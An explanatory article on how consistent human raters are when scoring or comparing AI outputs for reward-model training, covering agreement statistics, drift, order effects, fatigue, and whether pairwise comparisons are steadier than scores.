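# Rating Interfaces and the Consistency of Human Scores Used to Train AI

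## What does it mean for a rater to be consistent, and how is it measured?

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgements. They pay people to score outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, or to pick the better of two, and the system learns to produce more of what these raters judged good. But a rater who gives an answer 4 out of 7 on Monday may give the same answer 5 on Thursday, and a colleague may give it 6. Some of this inconsistency depends on the rating interface, the screen where raters do their work. It may have a slider or a pair of buttons, and it may show examples with known scores or let raters see and change their earlier scores.

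Researchers measure rater consistency in two ways. Intra-rater consistency is how closely one person's scores match when they score the same items again. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's scores for the same items match. High intra-rater consistency doesn't guarantee high inter-rater agreement, because a strict rater may repeat every score exactly and still disagree with everyone else.

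### From human judgements to a reward model

Training an AI system takes far more feedback than people could give by hand. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an output is. Its predictions then serve as feedback for the main system, which adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher predicted reward. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds and marked one as better, or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare. A judgement of which of two outputs is better, without a score for either, is a pairwise comparison. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices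 into numbers:

P(output 1 preferred to output 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the reward model assigns to the two outputs. The probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one unit gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters see one pair ten times and pick output 1 nine times, the gap that best fits this pair alone is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they pick it only six times, the gap is about 0.4. Inconsistent choices therefore shrink the difference in quality that the reward model learns. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make some mistakes even when one output is far better. When raters give scores instead, the developer can train the reward model to predict the scores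 directly. If a strict rater marks everything one point low, that bias then enters the training data, whereas in a comparison it lowers both outputs equally and cancels out.

### The parts of a score

Statisticians treat a score as a sum of parts. In the standard version, which Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, set out, a score is an overall average plus an amount for the item, an amount for the rater and an error. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, apply the same idea to people who evaluate AI systems, and call the rater's amount severity. Neither formula has a term for drift, a gradual change in the standard a rater applies over a session or a project. With drift added, and the overall average folded into item quality, the formula is:

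score = item quality + rater's offset + drift + random error

Suppose an answer deserves a 5. The rater is always one point too strict, has become half a point stricter since the morning, and happens to read this answer half a point too generously. The rater will give it 5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.

A rater's offset doesn't lower intra-rater consistency, because it affects the original score and the repeat equally, but differences in offset between raters lower inter-rater agreement. Drift lowers intra-rater consistency, and also inter-rater agreement unless the raters drift in the same way at the same time. Random error lowers both intra-rater consistency and inter-rater agreement.

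Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. One may score a set of answers from 1 to 7, while another scores the same answers from 3 to 5. A model can represent this by multiplying item quality by a stretch factor for each rater. Different stretch factors lower inter-rater agreement. A fixed stretch factor does not by itself make a rater inconsistent, but a rater who uses a narrow range scores good and bad answers closer together, so random error of a given size obscures more of the difference between them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, name severity and this narrow use of the scale, which they call centrality, as two distortions in the human labels that developers use to train and assess AI.

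The error also includes lasting differences in how raters judge particular answers. For instance, a rater may like one answer more than colleagues do because it uses a method the rater knows from work. If each rater scores each item only once, no calculation can separate such a difference from a slip of attention, as Mondal and colleagues point out. Repeat scores can separate them, because only the lasting difference recurs.

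Rater offsets can be large enough to hide whether an AI is improving. In Zhang and Esposito's study, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews, in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter reviewer joined and took roughly half of each later batch. The two differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the AI's raw scores seemed to level off. After correction for this difference, the AI's measured reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. The correction was possible because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, but it assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If both had grown more lenient together, the corrected scores would show the same rise without any improvement in the AI.

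A simple sum can give impossible results on a scale with five fixed steps, so many researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, which works with odds instead. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to human and AI raters of text summaries:

log odds of a score one step higher = summary quality − rater severity − severity of the dimension − threshold for that step

The dimension is the aspect of the summary being judged, and high scores are harder to earn on some aspects than on others. Each extra unit of rater severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. More elaborate versions of the model allow for shifts in severity, personal response styles or differences in consistency between raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews several of these and notes that the usual assumption that a rater is equally severe towards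 every subject may be unrealistic.

### Agreement statistics

Suppose rater A gives five answers the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and rater B gives the same answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Both rank the answers in the same order, but B scores each one a point higher. How consistent they appear depends on the statistic, because they have 0% exact agreement but a correlation of 1.

| Statistic | A against B | What it leaves out |
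|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0 | Matches by luck; the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | The size of a miss |
| Krippendorff's alpha, exact matches | −0.10 | The size of a miss; who gave which score |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.80 | Who gave which score |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | Offset and stretch |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | Offset |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 | Whether a gap comes from offset or error |

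Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of scores match exactly. A and B never match, so their percent agreement is 0, just as it would be if they were four points apart. Percent agreement also includes matches that happen by chance. If two raters each independently mark 90% of answers acceptable, they will match on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa removes that luck:

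κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. Two raters who match on 85% of answers, where chance would give 82%, have a kappa of only 0.17. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, that kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when one label dominates, as in this example. For A and B, chance would produce 16% agreement, but they never agree, so their kappa is negative. A weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

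Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing scores, so it suits projects where each rater sees only some of the items. The researcher must choose how to measure disagreement, and that choice can decide the result. If only exact matches count, A and B agree slightly less than expected by chance. With squared distance, the observed disagreement is 1 and the expected disagreement is 5, so alpha is 0.80. Because the calculation pools everyone's scores, alpha does not show whether a gap comes from one lenient rater or from random error among all of them.

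Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. As James notes, two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if one rater systematically scores higher than the other.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, builds on the division of a score into parts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, where variance is a measure of how widely values spread. Mondal and colleagues give two versions:

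consistency ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

For A and B, the estimated item variance is 2.5, the rater variance is 0.5, and the error variance is 0 because the gap between them never changes. The consistency ICC is 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83. Both describe a single rater's score; the average of several raters' scores is usually more reliable. "Consistency" here means that the gap between raters stays fixed, not that one rater scores the same way over time. Liljequist and colleagues treat a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC as a sign of systematic offset and advise reporting both when that happens.

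Even the consistency ICC falls when one rater spreads scores more widely than another. If a rater C gave the five answers 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the correlation with A would still be 1, but the consistency ICC would be 0.80. The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. If A had given 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and B 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, they would still be exactly one point apart, but the absolute-agreement ICC would drop to 0.50. A low ICC for a batch of very similar answers may therefore reflect the batch more than the raters.

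Whether offsets matter depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that differences in level between ratings of attractiveness may have little effect if the aim is to rank faces, but they matter if researchers select faces above a fixed score. In AI training, much depends on which rater scores which answers. If A and B both score all five answers, their average ranks the answers correctly. But if they split the work, with A scoring the third answer and B scoring the second, both answers receive a 4. The reward model then learns that the two are equally good, although both raters would put the third answer higher.

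### Scoring the same items twice

The same statistics can compare a rater's scores with that rater's earlier ones. In a test-retest design, raters score a set of items, wait, and score them again. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, in which people labelled the sentiment of sentences, repeated 72 items after about seven days. Raters matched their own earlier labels 77% of the time with detailed instructions and 80% with minimal ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of paired AI responses, and it reversed the order of the two responses when it repeated a pair. This reversal is essential in pairwise comparisons because a rater who always clicks the left-hand output would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

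The time between the two ratings matters because raters may remember their first scores. *We need more replication research* gives the general rule for questionnaires that the interval should be long enough for memory and practice effects to fade, but short enough that the respondents themselves don't change. A rater who repeats a remembered score also repeats its error, which the calculation then counts as a lasting property of the item. If the true retest ICC is 0.6 and the rater remembers and repeats half of the scores, the measured ICC will be 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. An interface can inflate the retest ICC in the same way if it shows raters their earlier scores for the items being retested.

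Very high retest figures are suspect because people may remember their earlier answers. In *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Academic Resilience Scale-30*, 140 Greek health workers filled in the same questionnaire twice, 15 days apart, and the ICCs for single questions ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. The paper lists memory as one possible reason. The health workers were describing themselves, which is probably easier to recall than a score for one chatbot answer among hundreds, so memory may be less of a problem after two weeks for people who rate AI output.

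Researchers in language technology seldom run retests. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that report intra-rater agreement. Fifteen of these give too little detail to work out the interval between ratings, and in most of the others, raters repeated the items within the same session, when memory is freshest. Two of the papers varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. Either fading memory or drift could explain this, and a retest alone cannot distinguish between them.

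During a long wait before a retest, raters can change their understanding of a category or quality as they see more items. This is called concept evolution, and it lowers the retest score even when the later judgements are better. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared labels from before and after a long annotation project and found a mean alpha of 0.44 between each person's two sets. The paper describes this as quite low, but adds that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence.

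A single retest figure can also combine stable and unstable parts of a judgement. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had written the labelling scheme. The study covers one person on an unusual task, but a rater who reliably spots the flawed paragraph in an AI's answer and wavers over how many points to deduct would show the same split.

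Considering intra-rater and inter-rater agreement together may help explain why raters disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues propose that raters who are consistent individually but differ from one another probably hold different legitimate views, while raters who are inconsistent both with themselves and with one another probably face an ambiguous item or are doing poor work. This is plausible, but their own test did not confirm it. Two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they agreed poorly with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47), and their categories did not predict the agreement figures. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, instead combine the two figures into one reliability score per rater, with an adjustable weight. This is convenient for deciding whose labels to trust, but a low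 combined score does not show whether a rater is erratic or merely in a minority.

### Consistency and validity

Scores are valid if they measure the quality that the designers want to measure. Consistent scores may not be valid. For example, a rater who awards one point per hundred words would give each answer the same score again next month, and two raters who follow that rule would agree perfectly. Every statistic in the table above would be 1, even though the scores would measure only length.

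*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes precision (low variation over repeated judgements) from unbiasedness (low systematic error). Among the biases it lists is a preference for outputs that are long or sound expert. Retests cannot detect such a preference because it is the same each time. Shvets similarly warns that stable output from AI models is not evidence that they understand. The models repeated their own labels of the myths far more closely than the human expert did, though over much shorter gaps.

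Checking whether ratings are valid requires evidence from outside the ratings. Metz and colleagues suggest testing raters on items whose correct scores the researchers already know, which is feasible in experiments but harder where human opinion is the only standard. Zhang and Esposito used customer complaints and found that support tickets about the AI's interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, in line with the rise in the reviewers' adjusted scores. Complaints are also an imperfect check, because only some users who encounter a fault report it, and how readily they do so can change with the mix of users.

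## How consistent are the people who rate AI outputs, and why do their scores move?

Few researchers have asked people to rate the same AI outputs twice. In one test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, while random choices would match about 50% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Choices that a rater had first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers left them out when they tested models.

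Text labelling gives similar results. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers do four labelling tasks of 50 items each, then repeat them two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74% of the time and matched one another 67% of the time. Individual workers repeated between 67% and 82% of their labels, so a few careless people cannot explain the result. Abercrombie and colleagues note that the 74% is very close to the 74.5% for hate speech in an earlier study, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. The researchers chose texts on which previous raters had disagreed, so ordinary items would probably give higher figures. But the workers had only two or three labels to choose from, so some of their matches were luck.

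Consistency was also modest on a harder task. The 25 raters in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* read AI-written dialogues and marked which of 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, each one contained. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again, over roughly four weeks. *IMPACTeen* (2026), which describes the same design, adds that raters lost access to their earlier labels before the last round. The mean intra-rater alpha was 0.44, with 0.51 for psychologists and communication experts and 0.39 for teachers, parents and adolescents. Alpha between different raters was only about 0.32.

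Agreement between people is easier to study because nobody has to come back. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people score AI responses to 100 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100 that did not show the number. Some read the responses and others heard them in a synthetic voice. The ICC for a single rater was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the average of about nine raters, it was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. The rise follows from a standard formula for the average of k raters:

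ICC of the average = k × single-rater ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × single-rater ICC)

For text, a single rater's score has an estimated reliability of 0.24, so about three-quarters of the variation in scores comes from the rater or from error. Averaging the scores of three raters raises the reliability to 0.49, and averaging five raises it to 0.61. Even a reliable average can depend on whether people read or hear the response. The text group and the audio group favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, although they agreed more often when the difference in scores was large.

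Agreement can be far higher. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses. Their averaged scores had an ICC of 0.996, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. Agreement could be this high when the responses differ plainly in quality or the criteria leave little to judge. No single number therefore describes how consistent people are when they rate AI outputs.

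### Similar prompts, different scores

Most preference datasets contain no deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public ones for accidental repeats and near-repeats. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses in their own conversations from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

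The PRISM figure is shaky. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis involved the same response. In nearly all the others, the rater had scored different responses to one prompt, so there may have been good reason for the scores to differ.

The best evidence in PRISM comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the prompt, the response and the AI model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues picked these pairs because the scores differed, so the pairs show how far a score can move but not how often.

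PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to be the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Raters may have seen a difference between the reactor prompts that the researcher did not, because as a group they scored one 15 points higher than the other.

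Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens to labels without the inconsistent raters. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's scores were picked at random

On average, the half of raters with the lower ratios scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping one half of the raters would move the overall average by only about half as much. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulated five-rater panels described in their appendix, the verdict flips for 17 prompts if only the more consistent half votes and for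 11 if only the less consistent half does. The appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure, or how many verdicts would flip with a random half of the raters.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency, because it involves no repeated ratings. A rater who scores a cautious question about self-injury 10 and a dangerous one 90 gets a high ratio, while a rater who scores every prompt on the theme 90 gets a low one. The second rater may simply be stricter or less discerning, which would also explain why low ratios go with high harm scores. The analysis shows that the choice of raters can change safety labels, but not that the remaining labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

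### Drift over a project

Agreement between raters can fall a lot over a long project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Tweet length and language mixing did not explain the decline. The students had discussed their disagreements on 65 practice tweets before they began, and the standard they shared then may have faded.

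The time between labels predicted agreement best. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets where the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Drift could produce this pattern, since the students' standards have more time to diverge over a longer gap. But all three labelled the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together, even though the paper describes their work as independent. The long gaps also came mostly in later batches, when the students had tests and deadlines. Because nobody labelled a tweet twice, the data cannot show whose standard changed.

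Scores move less in shorter sessions. Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average scores over 20 trials. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people labeled tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive". The order of the tweets was random, so their content should not explain the decline. Raters may have grown used to offensive language or tired of the task, but the results don't show which.

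An interface can detect drift by showing raters some items more than once. To reduce drift, it would have to give them a stable point of comparison, such as reference examples or their own earlier scores. Labeling sentiment or hate speech is simpler than scoring a long chatbot answer, so these results are a better guide to the direction of drift in AI training scores than to its size.

### The influence of the previous item

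A rater's last score can affect the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested this with a regression:

score = constant + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × true quality + error

If raters judge each item purely on its merits, β₁ is zero. It is positive if the previous score pulls the next one towards it, as in anchoring, and negative if it pushes the next one away. A negative β₁ can arise because a good item makes the next one look worse, or because raters expect labels to alternate more than they do, as gamblers expect red after a run of black.

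Mathur and colleagues found both patterns. In two tasks with only two possible labels, β₁ was negative. When people scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, it was positive, at 0.03 for good workers and 0.19 for those whose work had failed quality checks. The translation task is closer to AI training, since people were scoring the quality of a system's output. In that task, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poor translation than after a good one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order.

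The effect weakened with practice. Among good workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item set to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start. An experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) illustrates this difficulty. Workers saw items one at a time, could not go back, and had to place each in the top tenth of the set, the next tenth and so on, so they could only guess where the first item belonged.

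Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each rater the items in a different random order, so that the influence of the previous item varies between raters and tends to cancel out in the average. This does not make any individual more consistent, though, and it helps little when only one person scores each response. Mixing different questions might do more. Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect of the previous item among good workers who rated headlines for several emotions in turn, possibly because six other ratings came between one score for anger and the next. That dataset was small, so the evidence is tentative.

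Averages can also hide the effect of longer runs of similar texts. A rater who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that several highly subjective texts in a row made the next one seem more objective. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated the second response in a pair slightly higher, whether they read it or heard it. Interfaces can easily randomise the order of the responses so that this preference doesn't favour one AI system over another.

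### Fatigue and speeding up

Raters usually get faster, but speed is a poor sign of carelessness. In the study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, the typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Most of the speedup came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most sharply after speed had levelled off. Broukhim and colleagues also saw people speed up without any shift in their average scores. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, raters spent 5.9 minutes on each repeated dialogue, down from 6.6 the first time, but rated their workload about a fifth higher, so they may have been trying harder while working faster.

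Long runs of the same label are a more promising warning sign. In the Setswana project, the average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. Runs also lengthen when a batch contains more tweets of one sentiment, so the increase is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it.

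Other evidence suggests that work doesn't simply get worse as people complete more items. *Cascading Biases* (2022) looked for shortcuts among crowdworkers, such as spending little time or picking the first option. The number of items a worker had already completed had almost no correlation with any of these shortcuts (−0.09 to 0.02). The workers were writing questions about passages, which may be less monotonous than scoring one response after another.

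An interface could suggest a break after a set time or when a rater keeps giving the same score. Requiring a minimum time per item seems less useful, because faster raters were not less consistent in these studies. Having raters score some items twice would show whether breaks help, because it measures consistency directly.

### The rater's emotional state

Raters can spend hours reading violent, abusive or upsetting text. A distressed rater might come to prefer gentler responses, or lose patience with cautious ones. If everyone on a project reads similar material, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Averaging their scores would not remove the shift, and a reward model could learn it as if it were a lasting human preference.

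The idea that distressing items affect later ratings is still a hypothesis. The raters in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* reported more frustration after the second round, and some described negative feelings about dialogues that seemed unrealistic, but the researchers did not test whether these feelings changed any labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that psychological traits explained almost none of the difference in inconsistency between raters, but lasting traits reveal little about someone's mood on a given day. Researchers could test the hypothesis by having people judge the same neutral pairs before and after a distressing batch, and comparing them with people who read a neutral batch instead. An interface could limit any effect by spreading distressing items out, and a short question about mood would help researchers detect it.

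### Items with no clear answer

Some scores move because the item supports more than one reasonable judgement. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that labels can vary even when people do their best, because an item is ambiguous, a rater is uncertain or several answers are correct. Close judgements seem to account for much of the instability. In the Setswana tweets, confusion between negative and neutral was more than three times as common as between positive and neutral, which Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute to indirect and ironic political comment. Among the influence techniques, raters kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face" (making a large request before a smaller one) but only 41% for the much vaguer "liking".

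Clearer definitions can help with vague categories, but no interface can give raters a clear preference between responses they find equally good. It can let them record a tie or say they are unsure, so that an arbitrary choice is not recorded as a firm preference. Designers cannot easily identify such items in advance, since even the experts Abercrombie and colleagues recruited could not agree on which items were ambiguous.

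Raters can disagree even when each of them is sure of their score. In a case study from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), stable differences between individual raters contributed more to disagreement than random variation did. Helping each rater be more consistent would not remove these differences.

### Noise, learning or no preference

Researchers disagree about what a changed score means. The usual assumption in AI training is that the change is noise around a real preference, which enough ratings will reveal. Averaging nine text raters raised the ICC from 0.24 to 0.74, which supports this view. But averaging removes only errors that differ between raters. An influence that all raters share can remain even after averaging 15 of them, as the machine translation data show.

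*How Annotation Trains Annotators* makes the fullest case for another view, that raters change their labels because they learn. In the second round, raters used almost the same number of technique labels but applied them differently, often replacing a broad label such as "liking" with a more specific one. They also wrote more detailed comments and felt more confident. An AI model that received 30 of the later examples matched the raters' labels on other dialogues slightly better than one that received 30 early ones (0.536 against 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1).

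These gains are small, and learning is not the only explanation for them. After the first round, the raters attended a session to clear up misunderstandings. The later labels and the test set labels were both made after that session, so the model may have scored better because they shared the same conventions. Learning alone also does not easily explain the difference between groups. Experts changed their labels least but showed the clearest signs of improvement, while non-experts changed theirs more and agreed with one another no better than before. Some learning is likely, but a changed label is weak evidence of it.

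A rater's judgments can change in a regular way without improving. Shvets compared one expert's readings of Sumerian myths and found that the same functions often appeared in the same order but began one segment earlier or later. In two of the three myths, this happened about twice as often as expected by chance. Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern, so the result needs to be confirmed with other readers.

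Ghafouri and colleagues defend a third view, that in some cases no settled preference exists. They cite Converse's 1964 study of political surveys, in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when they were later asked the same question again. Such people may answer out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral chatbot answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A rater might think of the answer's balance one day and its evasiveness the next.

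Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 identical PRISM pairs and attributed 57% to the absence of any preference, 32% to preferences constructed on the spot, 9% to confusion about the task and 2% to a real but unsettled view. These percentages depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They assigned pairs to the first group partly because they could not imagine a stable preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar small talk ended up there. A bored rater who moved the slider carelessly would produce the same inconsistent scores as a rater with no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but a rater can pass a check and still pay little attention to a greeting such as "Hello".

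Inconsistent choices can contain useful information. A person who picks response A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn from that. But weak preferences are hard to distinguish from absent ones. Suppose that raters favour one response in every pair and choose it 80% of the time. When they rate the pairs again, they will match their earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Now suppose that they have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the rest. They will match in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of cases. Both groups would reproduce the result in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even though the second has no preference on 64% of pairs. The instability of the "slightly better" choices suggests that the strength of preference varies from pair to pair, but it does not show that any preference is absent.

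More rounds of rating would help distinguish learning from random error. If raters are learning, their second and third sets of scores should agree more closely than their first and second, provided that the intervals are equal and memory does not explain the gain. Random error should affect both comparisons equally. For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They acknowledge that these repeats alone cannot show whether raters lack a preference or construct one as they rate, because that also requires changes in wording.

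The right interface depends on why a rater's scores move. Recall support could reduce random error, but it could also keep a rater who is still learning from correcting an early mistake. If a rater has no view at all, recall support would only inflate the retest figures.

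## Are comparisons steadier than scores?

A pairwise comparison cancels drift as well as the rater's offset, because a rater who sees both outputs at once applies the same standard to both, however strict it is that day.

Suppose the random error has variance s² for each item, and the rater's standard shifts independently between sessions with variance t². The rater scores one answer on Monday and another on Thursday. The difference between the scores is:

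difference = true gap + (drift₁ − drift₂) + (error₁ − error₂)

The variances of independent terms add, so the error in this difference has variance 2s² + 2t². In a side-by-side comparison, the drift terms cancel and only 2s² remains. If s and t are both half a point and one answer is truly a point better, separate scores will rank the worse answer higher about 16% of the time, while a comparison will do so about 8% of the time. The advantage grows if different people score the two answers, because their offsets differ too. It largely disappears if one rater scores both answers within a few minutes, since the rater's standard has little time to shift.

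This calculation assumes that random error is equally large in both formats, but comparisons may reduce it as well. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, which the researchers then converted into comparisons. Other workers directly picked the larger of two quantities. The direct comparisons had lower error rates in all seven tasks. For distances, the rate was 17%, against 46% for the converted numbers, and for counting spelling mistakes it was 40% against 46%. Drift is unlikely to explain the difference, because the typical worker finished in under ten minutes, and a constant offset cannot explain it, because it would not change the order of one person's answers. People therefore seem to compare two things more accurately than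 they can score each and subtract.

### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two answers shows which one the rater prefers, but not how much better it is or whether either answer is good. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of that difference from repeated choices, but only if raters are somewhat inconsistent, because if everyone always picks the better answer, the choices show only the order.

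Rewards learned from comparisons also have no fixed scale. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on scores and on comparisons of the same AI responses. Their best comparison-based model gave rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a set of test responses, and no reward in that range marks a response as good by itself. The models trained on scores typically predicted values between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. A developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed standard therefore needs scores.

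Raters can recover some of the lost information by recording the strength of their preference. Wang and colleagues offered three levels, from "slightly better" to "much better", and used the level, m, as a weight in training:

loss = −m × log(probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice)

When comparisons are weighted by strength of preference, a "much better" pair (m = 3) counts three times as much as a "slightly better" pair (m = 1). On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better of two responses, accuracy was 91.5% with plain comparisons, 92.7% with weighted ones and 93.0% with helpfulness scores. A model trained first on the scores and then on the weighted comparisons reached 93.7%. Strength ratings bring back some of the problems of scores, though, since one rater's "better" may be another's "much better". Agreement between raters, measured by weighted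 kappa, was only 0.49 for the raw preferences and rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner.

### Consistency over time and between raters

Direct evidence on stability over time comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on users' stated tastes. Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011), in *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, found that users' comparisons were almost 20% more stable than their ratings on a multi-point scale. The direction of this result probably applies to AI training better than its size does, because people may remember how they feel about a familiar item, while a rater usually reads an AI's answer for the first time.

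The evidence that comparisons are steadier is weaker for machine translation, which is closer to AI training. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students score 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compare the same translations in 400 pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice. The mean intra-rater alpha was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for scores, but individual raters varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Inter-rater agreement was almost identical, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for scores.

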